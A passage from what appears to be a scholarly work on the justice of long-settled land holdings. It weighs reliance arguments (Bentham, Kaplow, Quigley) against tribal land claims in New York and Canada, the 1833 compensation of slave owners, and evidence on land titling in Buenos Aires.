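The Madrid museum can say that it relied on a rule that legislators later changed. Reliance means the plans and investments people make in the belief that a rule or holding will last. Legislators upset such plans whenever they raise a tax or ban a pesticide, and few people think everyone who loses money should be compensated. Anyone who defends present holdings by appealing to reliance therefore has to explain why these holders deserve protection when many others who lose out from changes in the law do not.

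### Bentham on expectation

In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham, who judged laws by the happiness they produce, argues that property exists only because of law. Without law, workers couldn't keep what they make. He also argues that our expectations join the successive moments of our lives into a whole and link us to our descendants. When a legislator upsets an expectation that the law created, the victim loses the thing and also suffers what Bentham calls the "pain of disappointed expectation".

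Reliance is a reason to respect holdings even when doing so prevents no fights. Hume imagined creatures too weak to make anyone feel their resentment. Such creatures could still have hopes, and Bentham would count the pain they felt when those hopes were disappointed.

The reason also seems to favour Dov over Eva. He has planned his life around the field, while she has never had it, and Bentham regards never having had a thing as a merely negative evil. But Ana's family had plans for the field too, and Bentham condemns conduct like Bram's. In *Principles of the Civil Code* he criticises the Romans harshly for founding colonies by dispossessing the legitimate owners in conquered countries. He thinks this taught them to violate property at home, which led to endless demands to redivide the land.

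Bentham wants events to match the expectations "to which the laws have given birth", so it matters what the law led Dov and Eva to expect. Under a twelve-year limitation period, Dov could expect to keep the field. If claims to stolen land never expired, Eva could expect to recover it, and Dov would be wrong to expect to keep it.

### The case for leaving losses where they fall

American tax lawyers used to assume that when Congress ended a tax break, people who had already invested because of it should keep it. Graetz (1977), in *Legal Transitions*, challenged this view, and Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extended the challenge to court rulings, regulation and government seizures of land. Kaplow argues that uncertainty about government policy is much like any other uncertainty. A farmer who plants vines does not know what frosts, wine prices or wine taxes the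 next twenty years will bring. If nobody compensates him for losses from frost or falling prices, it is unclear why the government should compensate him for losses from a higher wine tax.

Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares refunds to flood relief to explain the harm they can do. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much beside rivers, because they keep the profits in dry years while taxpayers cover the flood losses. Similarly, a landowner who expects full payment for whatever the state demolishes has no reason to avoid building on the likely route of a highway. Cautious owners can buy insurance instead, and because insurers charge more for bigger buildings in riskier places, the owners still have a reason to be careful.

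Kaplow also points out that reforms create gains as well as losses. Landowners who demand payment when a new road lowers the value of their houses rarely offer to give up the gain when a road raises it.

His argument applies surprisingly well to old land claims. If courts returned stolen land without compensating the buyer, an insurer asked to cover Cleo's title would have searched the records and might have found the family's documents. Dov would have thought harder before building. But the rule would also deter some honest people from buying land whose records are merely incomplete.

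### Exempting the old factory

Legislators often protect people from reform by exempting whatever already exists, a practice lawyers call grandfathering. The name comes from laws in the American South that excused men from voting tests if their grandfathers had been able to vote, which in practice excused whites.

Suppose Dov can build a dye works for 100. It would earn 60 in its first decade and 60 in its second, and it would discharge dye into the river, which is legal. There is a 40% chance that after ten years a town downstream will start drinking the water. Parliament would then ban the discharge, and the works would have to close. If it stayed open, it would do 90 of harm to the town in the second decade. Ignoring interest, Dov can expect the following:

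| Policy if Parliament bans the discharge | Dov's average profit if he builds | Does he build? | Average cost to others | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ban covers everyone | -4 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Existing works are exempt | 20 | Yes | 36 | -16 |
| The government pays Dov 60 to close | 20 | Yes | 24 | -4 |

Without protection, Dov takes the risk to the town into account and decides not to build. An exemption makes building profitable for him but causes a net loss for everyone combined. Paying him to close also encourages him to build, but the dye stops once the town needs the water, so Kaplow prefers compensation to grandfathering when a government is going to offer relief anyway. If the chance of a ban were only 10%, Dov would build without protection and make 14 on average, so refusing relief doesn't discourage every investment.

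An exemption can even leave the owner better off than if there had been no reform. If nobody may open a new dye works, Dov has fewer competitors and can charge more. Kaplow credits Graetz with this point.

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, argues for some exemptions from new rules without relying on what owners expected. People who complied with the old rule already provide part of the new rule's benefit, and it costs money to switch. Suppose Dov obeyed the law by fitting a filter that cost 20 and prevents 80 of harm. Engineers then invent one that costs 25 and prevents 95. A new factory should install the better filter, because its net benefit is 70 instead of 60. But replacing Dov's would cost 25 to prevent another 15 of harm, so he should keep the old one until it wears out.

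Shavell concludes that rules should be more stable than they would be if legislators ignored past compliance. This is a good reason not to demolish Dov's house, but a weak reason to let him keep it, because giving the field to Eva would leave the house standing. The only losses would be the cost of moving and whatever was useful only to Dov.

### When the government is the danger

Kaplow assumes that reforms are usually improvements and that people know in advance how the government will treat their losses. He acknowledges that the case for protection is much stronger without these assumptions.

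A majority can pass a law that ruins a minority, and officials can use regulation to punish their opponents. In the extreme case, a government seizes all the capital in the country and promises never to do it again. If the seizure is a surprise and people believe the promise, this is an ideal tax, since nobody can avoid it or has any reason to invest less afterwards. But few people will believe a government that has just done this. Kaplow observes that investors avoid countries where they fear expropriation, and that wealthy citizens try to move their money abroad.

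He suggests distinguishing expropriation from ordinary reform by asking whether it is good for people to anticipate the change. When manufacturers fear a ban on dangerous products, they make fewer of them, which is the point of the ban. When farmers fear that the government will seize their farms, they stop planting. Bram's eviction of Ana's family clearly belongs with the seizures. Eva's lawsuit is closer to the ban, because people who expect such suits will avoid land with a violent history.

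Critics also point out that many people can't insure against changes in the law, and Masur and Nash (2010) write that the private market fails to provide this protection. Kaplow thinks insurers cope well with rules that affect everyone alike but accepts that individuals often misjudge their risks. He would rather require them to buy insurance priced to reflect the risk than have taxpayers cover their losses.

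Logue (1996), in *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity, and the Benefits of Government Precommitment*, argues that guaranteeing people protection against some tax changes is efficient. A tax break that persuades people to build something resembles a contract. If investors think Congress may withdraw the tax break, Congress has to offer a larger one at the start to get the same amount of building. Kaplow replies that the cost to the Treasury is the wrong measure. If the tax break may turn out to be a mistake, it is better for people to build somewhat less while it lasts.

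Daniel Shaviro, a tax scholar who largely agrees with Graetz and Kaplow, makes an exception for what he calls accounting changes. If a government replaces its income tax with a tax on spending, a retired couple who paid income tax on their savings will pay tax again when they spend them, although nobody meant to discourage saving. In *Retroactivity in Law & Economics*, he says no general rule for or against relief can be right every time. He still thinks support for relief is usually too strong, because taxpayers want protection from losses but also want to keep their gains.

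Compensation can also persuade people to accept a reform. People who have paid a lot for taxi licences will fight any reform that lets everyone drive a taxi, and a payment may persuade them to stop. Kaplow warns that payments can buy off opponents of bad reforms as well as good ones, and tend to go to whoever has political influence. Expecting compensation for the loss of a privilege also makes the privilege more valuable, so groups will lobby harder to get it. Ramseyer and Nakazato (1989), in *Tax Transitions and the Protection Racket*, defend guaranteed relief on the ground that it would reduce lobbying over repeals. Kaplow thinks this overlooks the extra lobbying over the original laws.

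### Why expectations cannot choose the rule

Kaplow objects that Bentham's kind of argument is circular. People can reasonably expect compensation for changes in the law if governments always provide it, but not if governments never do. So we can't use people's expectations to decide whether governments should compensate them.

People's expectations about old holdings depend on the rule they live under. Suppose claims to stolen land expire after twelve years in one valley and never expire in another. After twelve years, someone holding a stolen field in the first valley expects to keep it, while someone whose field was stolen in the second expects to recover it. A judge in either valley could protect these expectations by applying the local rule, but they would not help a legislator decide which rule was better, because people in each valley would have got used to their own.

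Kaplow discusses a proposal to protect people only when the law had been settled for so long that change seemed very unlikely. He objects that such laws are hard to identify and that legal change is never instantaneous. By the time a legislature acts, people have usually seen the change coming, so the law no longer looks settled.

The circularity is a less serious problem for Bentham than it seems. Once a government has made a promise and people have built their lives on it, breaking it hurts them, even if the government should have promised something else. Bentham thinks that good laws conform to general expectation, and that ideally a law should be made before any expectation has formed. Legislators rarely have that chance, but he gives them a reason to make changes slowly and with warning, whatever rule they want to end up with.

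Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, considers another reply to Kaplow. Many people think it unfair to apply a new rule to old conduct, and because they dislike treatment they think unfair, it makes them worse off. Kaplow has to count this if welfare means getting what one prefers, as economists tend to assume, but he can more easily dismiss it if welfare consists of things that are objectively good for people. Kaplow accepts that such feelings would matter, but doubts they would be as strong in a world where people were used to insuring themselves.

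### Expectations built on injustice

Bentham's account also seems to protect thieves. A thief who thinks he has got away with stealing a car will be disappointed when the police arrive. Philosophers who write about legitimate expectations try to explain why his disappointment counts for little or nothing.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan raised the subject in a 1975 discussion of John Rawls. He imagined a government programme that encourages people to train as medical technicians and then closes while some are still preparing to enter it. Even if closing the programme was right, those people have lost time and money, and the government has made them less effective at planning their own lives.

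Quigley (2023), in *NIMBYism and Legitimate Expectations*, applies the idea to homeowners who oppose new flats in their neighbourhood. American governments have encouraged people to take out thirty-year mortgages, and nobody would sensibly do this without some idea of what the neighbourhood will be like later. Quigley thinks these homeowners may have a claim, even though their expectations are somewhat unjust to people who can't afford a home. He doesn't think the claim should stop the flats from being built, but it might justify some compensation.

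Quigley argues that an expectation encouraged by a government creates a claim only if the encouragement is fairly specific, as when an army promises a pension after twenty years' service. If any encouragement were enough, a student who took advanced courses could demand a place at Harvard.

The philosophers disagree about how much injustice an expectation can survive:

- Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha observe that if only expectations formed in a just society were legitimate, nobody would ever have had one. They accept expectations that fall within the range of what a fair procedure might have produced.
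- Alexander Brown thinks an expectation is legitimate if officials were responsible for creating it, even under an unjust regime. The public interest can still outweigh it. Brown (2011), in *Justifying compensation for frustrated legitimate expectations*, starts from the utilitarian idea of security of expectations but also looks for an alternative to it.
- Quigley counts an expectation only if the person did nothing wrong in forming it and in building a life on it. People may rely on moderately unjust laws, since they have to live under some laws or other, but not on egregiously unjust ones.

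On Quigley's test, Bram's hope of keeping the field does not count, because he knew he had stolen it. Cleo and Dov did nothing wrong, so their expectations probably count. But if Eva's family told her that the courts would honour their documents, her expectation may count too. The test therefore excludes Bram but does not decide between Dov and Eva, who are both innocent. It also suggests who should compensate the loser. If a public land registry listed Dov as the owner, the listing encouraged him to build, so the government that runs the registry has some responsibility for his loss if the court finds for Eva.

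Loewe's defence of citizens' expectations concerns whole territories. Truccone (2024), in *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, summarises him as saying that the expectations of people living now should take precedence over claims to get territory back. In his abstract, Loewe makes a weaker claim, that nobody may disregard these expectations. The difference matters in Patagonia, a case Truccone describes. Argentina's army conquered about 50 million hectares there in the late nineteenth century, killing many of the indigenous people and driving others onto infertile land. On the weaker claim, there is a strong reason not to expel the Argentines who live there now, but the government might still have to return public land, share power or pay compensation. If their expectations take precedence, the descendants of the expelled people can't get the territory back and could only seek other kinds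 of redress.

The stronger claim needs a further argument, because the original inhabitants also expected to keep their land, and, as with Moore's settlers, the state that sanctioned the newcomers' expectations was the same one that had taken the land. American courts have had to decide how far similar expectations defeat tribes' claims.

### Twenty million pounds for slave owners

In 1833 the British Parliament passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. The act set aside £20 million to compensate the owners, roughly 40% of what the government spent in a year. It freed about 800,000 people, so the owners' compensation averaged £25 per person freed, or about half the person's market value. The freed people got nothing. Most of them had to keep working for their former owners, largely without pay, under a system called apprenticeship. Parliament had meant the system to last for up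 to six years, but it ended in 1838.

The best case for the payment is that it bought consent. Many members of Parliament owned plantations or had friends who did, and London merchants had made loans secured by slaves. If they had delayed abolition by ten years, hundreds of thousands of people would have stayed enslaved for that time. A government can pay a kidnapper to release a child without admitting that he had any right to the child, and Parliament could have paid the owners in the same spirit. In the United States, Congress paid slave owners in Washington, D.C., in 1862 and offered money to any state that would free its slaves, but the slave states that President Lincoln approached refused. Slavery ended in the South only after a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

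The strength of this defence depends on whether Parliament had to pay. The comparison with the American South overstates the danger, because the Southern states could raise armies, whereas Caribbean planters were a small minority who needed British troops to protect them. When tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, soldiers put down the revolt, which is also a reminder that these settled holdings were never peaceful. The planters' power lay mainly in their influence in London, and historians can reasonably disagree about how long that would have delayed abolition.

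Parliament presented the money as compensation, not as a ransom. The act's full title refers to "the Persons hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves", which implies that the owners had a claim. That claim might have rested on reliance. British law had allowed people to buy slaves for generations, and governments had encouraged the trade. Some of the claimants were widows or orphans who had inherited a share in a plantation they had never seen. On Brown's view, the claimants' expectations may have had some weight because officials had helped to create them, though the public interest could easily outweigh them.

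Quigley would reject the claim entirely. He thinks anyone could have seen that slavery was wrong, so planning one's life around it was itself a wrong. Dov's situation is different from a slave owner's, because by living in his house he keeps a thing from Eva. A slave owner, even one who inherited her slaves, uses other people's lives against their will for as long as she holds them, so she can't say that the wrong ended before her time.

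The owners also had plenty of warning. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and in 1823 the House of Commons passed resolutions that anticipated the slaves' eventual freedom. In Kaplow's terms, fear of abolition without compensation would have been good, because people would have bought fewer slaves and paid less for them than if they had expected compensation.

Sympathy for the widows doesn't justify what Parliament did, because it could have given a modest pension to anyone whom abolition left destitute. It paid according to the number and value of the slaves, so the largest sums went to the people who had held the most. If Parliament owed anyone compensation, it owed it to the slaves, whose work had made them worth buying. In the United States, the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, made claims for the loss or emancipation of slaves "illegal and void".

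## Tribal land claims and settled expectations in court

Landowners in central New York have relied on their deeds for about two hundred years, and many of those deeds trace back to land the state bought from Iroquois tribes in violation of federal law. Between 1970 and 2015, several tribes sued for the land or for money. When a claim comes long after the original wrong, the person who committed it is probably dead, but the tribes could sue the State of New York, which had made the purchases itself and could still pay for them.

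### The purchases and the right to sue

In 1790 Congress passed the first Nonintercourse Act, which made sales of tribal land invalid unless they were made at a public treaty under federal authority. The Supreme Court recounted the history of the Oneida's land in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005). The Oneida sold most of their land to New York in 1788 and kept a reservation of 300,000 acres, which the United States guaranteed in a 1794 treaty. New York kept buying Oneida land, including 100,000 acres in 1795 over the objections of George Washington's administration. Later administrations stopped objecting, and federal agents encouraged the Oneida to move west.

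By 1920 the Oneida had 32 acres left, and they had nearly lost those too. A buyer had persuaded a state court to evict the families who lived there. A federal court put them back because the sale lacked federal approval and the Oneida had never given up the land, so possession helped the tribe keep the only land it still held.

The Oneida long pursued claims against the federal government. In 1970 they brought a test case against two New York counties, asking for two years' rent on 872 acres. The lower courts dismissed it because they thought it raised no question of federal law. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1974, and in 1985 it ruled that the tribe could recover damages for the loss of its right to possess the land, which had been sold 190 years earlier. But the justices left open whether fairness to others might limit what the Oneida could get.

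### What laches normally requires

Under the doctrine of laches, a court can refuse a remedy because the claimant sued too late and granting it would be unfair. A defendant normally has to prove that the claimant delayed unreasonably and that the delay harmed him. If Eva had known about her claim for ten years and watched Dov build his house, he could plead laches. If she had sued a week after finding her documents, he would have trouble showing that she had delayed unreasonably, however much the house had cost.

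A limitation period expires on a fixed date, whereas laches depends on what the two sides did. Judges have also traditionally applied laches to requests for orders they can choose to grant or refuse, such as injunctions, and rarely to claims for money.

### The parcels in Sherrill

In 1997 and 1998 the Oneida bought several parcels in the city of Sherrill at market prices. The land was inside their old reservation, and they had last held it in 1805. The tribe ran a petrol station, a convenience store and a textile business there and refused to pay the city's property taxes. It argued that because it now held both its ancient title and the modern deed, it governed the parcels again and the city could not tax them.

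Eight of the nine justices ruled for the city. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the tribe could not revive "embers of sovereignty that long ago grew cold". She noted that the state and its towns had governed the area for two centuries, that over 99% of its people were not Indian, and that the Oneida had not asked a court to return their land until the 1970s. She reasoned that a checkerboard of tribal and state jurisdiction would burden local government and affect the neighbours. She added that Congress had provided another route by allowing the federal government to hold land in trust for a tribe, free of local tax.

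Ginsburg drew on laches and the related doctrines of acquiescence and impossibility. Acquiescence can give a state authority over territory because others have long accepted its control. Courts have used impossibility when land has passed to too many private owners for it to be returned. The city had not raised any of the three doctrines in its arguments to the Supreme Court.

Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, although he had wanted to apply laches against the Oneida in 1985. He argued that only Congress can shrink a reservation or end a tribe's tax immunity. He also found it perverse that two centuries of reliance did not stop the tribe from claiming damages but did stop it from claiming a tax exemption on land it had bought openly.

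Nobody in Sherrill risked losing a home, so the case supports the stability argument less strongly than an eviction would. But the majority had reason to worry about who would govern. Someone living beside the tribe's textile business would have no vote in the tribe's government, and might have relied on the city's noise rules when buying the house.

### The Cayuga award

The Cayuga, another Iroquois nation, sold their 64,015-acre reservation to New York in 1795 and 1807. They got $1,800 a year for nearly all of it and a single payment of $4,800 for the rest. About six weeks before the first sale, the US Attorney General advised that only a federal treaty could make such a sale valid.

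The Cayuga sued in 1980 for the land and for lost rent. In 1999 the trial judge, Neil McCurn, refused to evict anyone and said that money would serve the Cayuga equally well. A jury put the land's current value at $35 million and 204 years of rent at $3.5 million, and subtracted $1.6 million that the state had already paid. McCurn then had to add interest, which the experts estimated at anywhere from zero to $1.75 billion. He started from the federal government's estimate and cut it by 60%, which brought the total to almost $248 million, all of it owed by the state.

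Three months after the Sherrill decision, the federal appeals court for New York cancelled the award by two votes to one. In the Second Circuit's *Cayuga Indian Nation of New York v. Pataki* (2005), the majority reasoned as follows:

1. The justices in Sherrill were worried about disruption, so their reasoning applies to disruptive tribal land claims in general.
2. A claim to possess land is disruptive in itself, because it puts settled ownership in doubt whichever remedy a judge chooses. The Cayuga had asked the court to evict tens of thousands of landowners.
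3. The $35 million was a substitute for eviction. Laches would have barred the claim for eviction from the start, so it bars the substitute.
4. Lost rent is damages for trespass, which requires that the claimant possess the land or have an immediate right to it. Laches prevents the Cayuga from getting possession, so they can't have the rent either.

McCurn had found that the Cayuga were not to blame for the delay. The majority acknowledged this finding but did not think it settled the question, because he had made it when considering interest and had also found that eviction would harm the landowners too much.

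The dissenting judge, Janet Hall, agreed that nobody should have to move. But she argued that laches should bar a remedy only as far as that remedy does harm, and she found nothing disruptive about the award, which came to about $13 for each of New York's 19 million residents. Hall also thought the fourth step was circular. The Cayuga had to prove that New York wrongfully kept them out, and a judge can accept this and still decline to put them back, just as a court can let Dov stay in his house without deciding that the field never belonged to Eva's family.

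She added that Congress had set a deadline for such claims and that the Cayuga had met it. Her reading fits the Sherrill opinion better, since Ginsburg wrote that the Court did not disturb its 1985 ruling on damages.

### Laches without fault

The Oneida's test case ended with an award of about $57,000. Their main lawsuit concerned 250,000 acres that New York had acquired between 1795 and 1846. After the Cayuga decision, the trial judge dismissed most of that lawsuit but kept a claim that the state had paid the Oneida far too little. He proposed revising the old agreements to include a fair price, which would have confirmed the sales and left every later owner secure.

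In *Oneida Indian Nation of New York v. County of Oneida* (2010), the Second Circuit also rejected the claim based on the unfairness of the original land contracts. The majority held that New York was immune from the claim, and reasoned that because a grossly unfair contract is invalid, the claim would still call the original transfers into question.

The Oneida objected that nobody had proved the usual elements of laches, which are unreasonable delay and harm to the defendants. The judges agreed that the trial court had found neither, but said this was "not ultimately important" because they had used "laches" as a convenient shorthand for a different defence, which they traced to Sherrill. Under that defence, judges consider how long ago the wrong happened instead of whether the claimant was at fault. Instead of harm to the defendant, they consider how disruptive the claim is to society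 and how far it upsets the justified expectations of people who had no part in the wrong.

This defence made it easy to dismiss later claims. The Onondaga asked for a declaration that they owned nearly 2.5 million acres, according to New York's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*. A judge dismissed the case in 2010 before either side had presented evidence, and the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Onondaga Nation v. State of NY* (2012). In 2014 the Second Circuit said the Cayuga, Oneida and Onondaga decisions also ruled out the claims of the Stockbridge-Munsee tribe. The next year it upheld the dismissal of a Shinnecock claim to thousands of acres around Southampton, as Mealey's *2nd Circuit* (2015) reported. The Supreme Court declined to review the Cayuga, Oneida and Onondaga decisions.

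### Three objections

Tribes had few chances to sue earlier. Federal courts did not accept jurisdiction over the Oneida's claim until 1974. States are also immune from lawsuits by tribes unless the states consent, so the Cayuga could pursue New York for damages only after the federal government joined their case in 1992. Ginsburg observed that for generations the Oneida had complained mostly about the United States rather than New York, but the United States was the only defendant they could sue, so they were not neglecting their claim.

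Ordinary adverse possession is less harsh on owners because it gives them a fixed period in which to sue. Pye could have gone to court at any time in the twelve years before it lost its farmland. Adverse possession does not run against tribal land, so the judges in the New York cases used other grounds to give landowners similar protection, and the tribes had no fixed deadline for bringing their claims.

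The second objection is that the state helped to create the expectations it relied on in court. New York bought the land illegally and sold it to settlers, whose successors trusted their deeds. Those successors deserve sympathy, but in the Cayuga case they no longer stood to lose their land, since McCurn had refused to evict them. Their attachment to it was therefore no reason to excuse the state from paying. McCurn did find, however, that the state had not deliberately set out to deprive the Cayuga of fair compensation.

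The third objection, that money leaves everyone's possession alone, was Hall's main point. The National Congress of American Indians told the Supreme Court that barring claims that sought only money was a dangerous standard. In the Oneida case, the federal government argued that payment would remove the doubt about present owners' titles. The Second Circuit replied that paying the land's full value would presumably have done the same in the Cayuga case, where the award was still overturned. This reply follows precedent but doesn't explain why paying for land would unsettle anyone's ownership of it.

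### The best defence of the rulings

A judge can't award damages for an illegal purchase without finding that it was illegal, and every later deed depends on that purchase. Owners also had some reason to fear that the tribes wanted more than money. The Cayuga still preferred eviction when their case reached the appeals court. The Oneida had said for thirty years that they would not disturb private owners, but in 2000 they tried to add 20,000 of those owners to the lawsuit as defendants. The trial judge refused to allow it and found that the tribe had acted in bad faith.

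Damages for a wrong committed in 1795 are also hard to calculate. When experts disagree by $1.75 billion about the interest alone, the award depends heavily on which one the judge believes. Today's taxpayers did not buy the land, and the federal government, which had a duty to stop the purchases, encouraged the Oneida to leave. Congress could divide the cost between the state and federal governments and settle all the claims together, but a court can only decide the case before it.

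Settled expectations are a good reason to refuse eviction and keep an award modest, but a poor reason to pay nothing. In the Cayuga case, a judge who doubted the interest could still have awarded the $36.9 million that the jury found before interest was added. A court can also make payment conditional on the tribe giving up its claim to the land. Taxpayers regularly repay money that the state borrowed before they were born. Congress had also already set a deadline for such claims that allowed the Cayuga to sue.

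None of these rulings depends on the purchases having become just, which the supersession thesis would require. Ginsburg called the wrongs done to the Oneida "grave, but ancient". The judges could therefore have left every owner in place and still ordered the state to pay, as McCurn did.

### A reservation that nobody ended

Fifteen years after Sherrill, the Supreme Court gave much less weight to long practice. Oklahoma had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, of serious sexual offences. He argued that the crimes had happened on a reservation the United States promised to the Creek Nation in the 1830s, and that only federal prosecutors can try Indians for such crimes on a reservation. Oklahoma had been bringing such prosecutions there itself for about a century. The reservation covers about three million acres, including most of Tulsa.

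In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for a five-justice majority that only Congress can end a reservation and that it had never ended the Creek reservation, however long Oklahoma had acted as though it had. Justice John Paul Stevens had made that argument in his dissent in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had rejected it in that case, joined Gorsuch's opinion. Chief Justice John Roberts warned in dissent that the ruling would destabilise the governance of eastern Oklahoma.

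The two decisions are compatible if long disregard can't remove a right but may limit how a court will enforce it. Gorsuch allowed for this when he named laches among the doctrines that protect people who have relied on a mistaken view of the law. McGirt was also contesting a prosecution, and no private owner could lose land if he won.

Courts then dealt with the disruption one problem at a time. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest criminal court ruled that convictions already final would stand. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the state prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. Oklahoma still lost authority it had exercised for generations, but recognising the reservation did not require undoing a century of government.

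### Two titles to the same land

In August 2025 a court in British Columbia declared that the Cowichan Tribes hold Aboriginal title to the site of a historic village in Richmond, near Vancouver. Under Canadian law, Aboriginal title is a right to land based on a people's occupation of it before the Crown claimed sovereignty. The site includes private land, and the judge, Barbara Young, held that the government unjustifiably infringed the Cowichan's title by granting this land to private owners. She found the Crown's and the city's titles defective. CityNews' *Aboriginal title can't apply to private land, Supreme Court of Canada decides* (2026) reports that she called Aboriginal title a "senior interest" compared with private ownership.

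The Cowichan had not asked the judge to cancel private titles, and she left them in place. Mondaq's *B.C. Court Dismisses Private Landowner's Application To Reopen Trial* (2026) explains that, in her view, Aboriginal title and private ownership can coexist, and the province must negotiate with the Cowichan to reconcile them. The ruling goes further than anything the New York tribes obtained, although it doesn't require any private owner to leave.

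New Brunswick's Court of Appeal took a different view that December in a case brought by the Wolastoqey Nation. It refused to declare Aboriginal title over private land, and one judge said that such a declaration would "sound the death knell of reconciliation" with other Canadians. According to Carpay (2026), in *BC should repeal DRIPA and protect homeowners' property titles*, the court left open the possibility of the Crown having to pay compensation while private owners kept their titles. That remedy is close to what Hall would have done for the Cayuga.

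The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the Wolastoqey's appeal in May 2026. That left the New Brunswick ruling in force without endorsing its reasoning, though British Columbia's attorney general called it promising for her own appeal. The Canadian and provincial governments, the city and the Cowichan are all appealing Young's decision, and Carpay says the main hearing is due in November 2027. *BC Court Of Appeal Confirms Aboriginal Title To Entire Claim Area* (Mondaq, 2026) describes a recent ruling by the court that will hear those appeals. The court granted the Nuchatlaht title to about 210 square kilometres of Nootka Island and said that proven Aboriginal title is a common law right, not a political concession. The Nuchatlaht had left private land out of their claim, so the ruling does not settle the dispute in Richmond.

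Carpay reports that nobody has recorded a sale in the Cowichan title area in the fifteen months since the decision, and that appraisers have modelled commercial property there at 40% to 70% below its earlier value. He runs an organisation that campaigns against rulings like this one, and modelled values are not sale prices. If he is right, his report supports the Second Circuit's view that a land claim can be disruptive even if nobody has to leave. But the disruption seems to come from owners not knowing what the Cowichan's title will mean for them, and an order for the Crown to pay compensation and confirm the owners' deeds would remove that uncertainty.

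Delay also mattered in Richmond, where it counted against a landowner. Montrose Properties, the largest private owner in the area, asked Young to reopen the trial because it had not taken part. She refused in June 2026. The Canadian Press' *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case* (2026) reports her reasoning that Montrose had received no formal notice but knew about the case and waited until long after the trial to ask to join. She therefore considered what the company knew and could have done, which the New York judges had decided they didn't need to do for the tribes.

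## Evidence on secure title, conflict and investment

If buyers have stopped buying in Richmond since the Cowichan ruling, their behaviour fits the stability argument, since they can no longer be sure who owns what. Economists have looked for the same behaviour elsewhere, mostly in poor countries where millions of people farm or build on land without a deed. Some ask whether people invest more when they can count on keeping their land, and others ask whether they fight less. Few researchers have set out to study whether either effect depends on how the holder got the land, which a defender of old holdings also needs to know.

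The effect of secure land rights on investment is hard to measure because investing in land may itself make rights to it more secure. Besley (1995), in *Property Rights and Investment Incentives*, examined this possibility in two regions of Ghana, where farmers may improve a plot partly to strengthen their claim to it. He also distinguished three ways in which secure rights might encourage investment. A farmer is surer of enjoying the results, can use the land as collateral, and can sell it for a price that reflects the improvements. Three years later he wrote that, with few exceptions, studies had found no strong evidence of an effect. Other researchers then looked for places where chance had decided who got secure title.

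### Squatters with deeds in Buenos Aires

In 1981 about 1,800 landless families, organised through a Catholic chapel, occupied wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. They divided it into regular plots to keep it from becoming a shantytown. They thought the land belonged to the state, but it was made up of thirteen privately owned tracts. The military government tried several times to evict the families. After democracy returned, the provincial legislature voted in 1984 to expropriate the land, compensate its owners and give the squatters title.

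The owners of eight tracts accepted the money, and the squatters there got their deeds in 1989. The owners of the other five sued for more. One lawsuit ended, and the squatters on that tract got deeds in 1998. The other four were still in court when *Property Rights for the Poor* (Galiani and Schargrodsky 2010) compared the families. No offer had been made in 1981, so the squatters could not have known then which owners would accept one. The plots lay next to each other, and the families who got deeds had been much like the others when they arrived.

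The right-hand column of the table below shows the average for families without a deed plus the estimated effect of having one. The last row covers only children aged 18 to 20 whose families got deeds in 1989.

| | Without a deed | With a deed |
|---|---|---|
| Walls of good quality | 50% | 70% |
| Roof of good quality | 32% | 47% |
| Floor area | 68 m² | 76 m² |
| People in the household | 6.1 | 5.1 |
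| Children who finished secondary school | 26% | 53% |

Families with deeds owned no more refrigerators or television sets than their neighbours without deeds, so Galiani and Schargrodsky doubt that the families built better houses simply because the gift of land had made them richer. They think the deeds made building more worthwhile. A house that a family is sure of keeping also gives the parents some security in old age, which may be why the families with deeds had fewer children and kept them in school longer.

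Deeds did little to help people borrow. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto had argued that title would let poor families borrow against their homes and start businesses. But only 4% of the families who got deeds in 1989 had ever received a mortgage, and household incomes did not rise. Participants at a 1962 Chase Manhattan Bank conference had already rejected mortgages in squatter settlements as unworkable (Priest 2025, *The Emergence of Property Rights*). In Peru, Field (2005), in *Property Rights and Investment in Urban Slums*, compared families that a national titling programme had reached with families it had not. Titling raised the rate of home renovation by more than two-thirds, and families paid for most of the extra work without loans.

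The Buenos Aires comparison is unusually clean, but it depends on what the owners of only thirteen tracts decided. Some families had also left by the 2003 survey. Those who had arrived before 1986 still lived on 70% of the plots where the government had offered deeds and on 62% of the others, and the ones who stayed may have been the keenest to improve their houses. This is less of a concern for the families who got deeds in 1998, who had left at about the same rate as the families without deeds and whose houses had also improved.

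Cameron, Whitney and Winters (2015), in *The effects of land titling on the urban poor*, reanalysed Galiani and Schargrodsky's data and reproduced the results. They could not obtain the original questionnaires, so they could not fully check how the measures were constructed. They also found that most of the improvement came from households whose original squatter had at least a primary education.

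The squatters' position was somewhere between Bram's and Dov's. They took the land themselves, but it was empty, and nobody lost a home. Although their holdings began in trespass, their houses improved once those holdings were secure, so investment does not seem to require a just origin. This supports the stability argument, because what Bram did does not make Dov's house any worse.

But the study does not show that leaving such holdings alone is better than correcting them. The law had already ruled out returning the land to the owners, who could dispute only the price. Families stayed where they were, with or without deeds. If the government had returned the tracts, the owners might have sold plots to other families, who might have built equally good houses. The government had also offered to pay the owners, much as a judge might leave Dov in his house and order compensation for Eva. Galiani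 and Schargrodsky say in a footnote that they did not study whether the deeds encouraged squatting elsewhere, and warn against ignoring this when judging such programmes.

### When the deed names the wrong person

*The Deregularization of Land Titles* (Galiani and Schargrodsky 2016) reports on a survey of 368 of the Buenos Aires plots in late 2010, 12 to 21 years after the squatters had received title. On 106 of them, the legal owner was no longer the person the residents regarded as the owner. The owners of 72 plots had died, and the heirs had completed the legal transfer of only 10. Buyers and sellers had documented 13 of the 33 sales.

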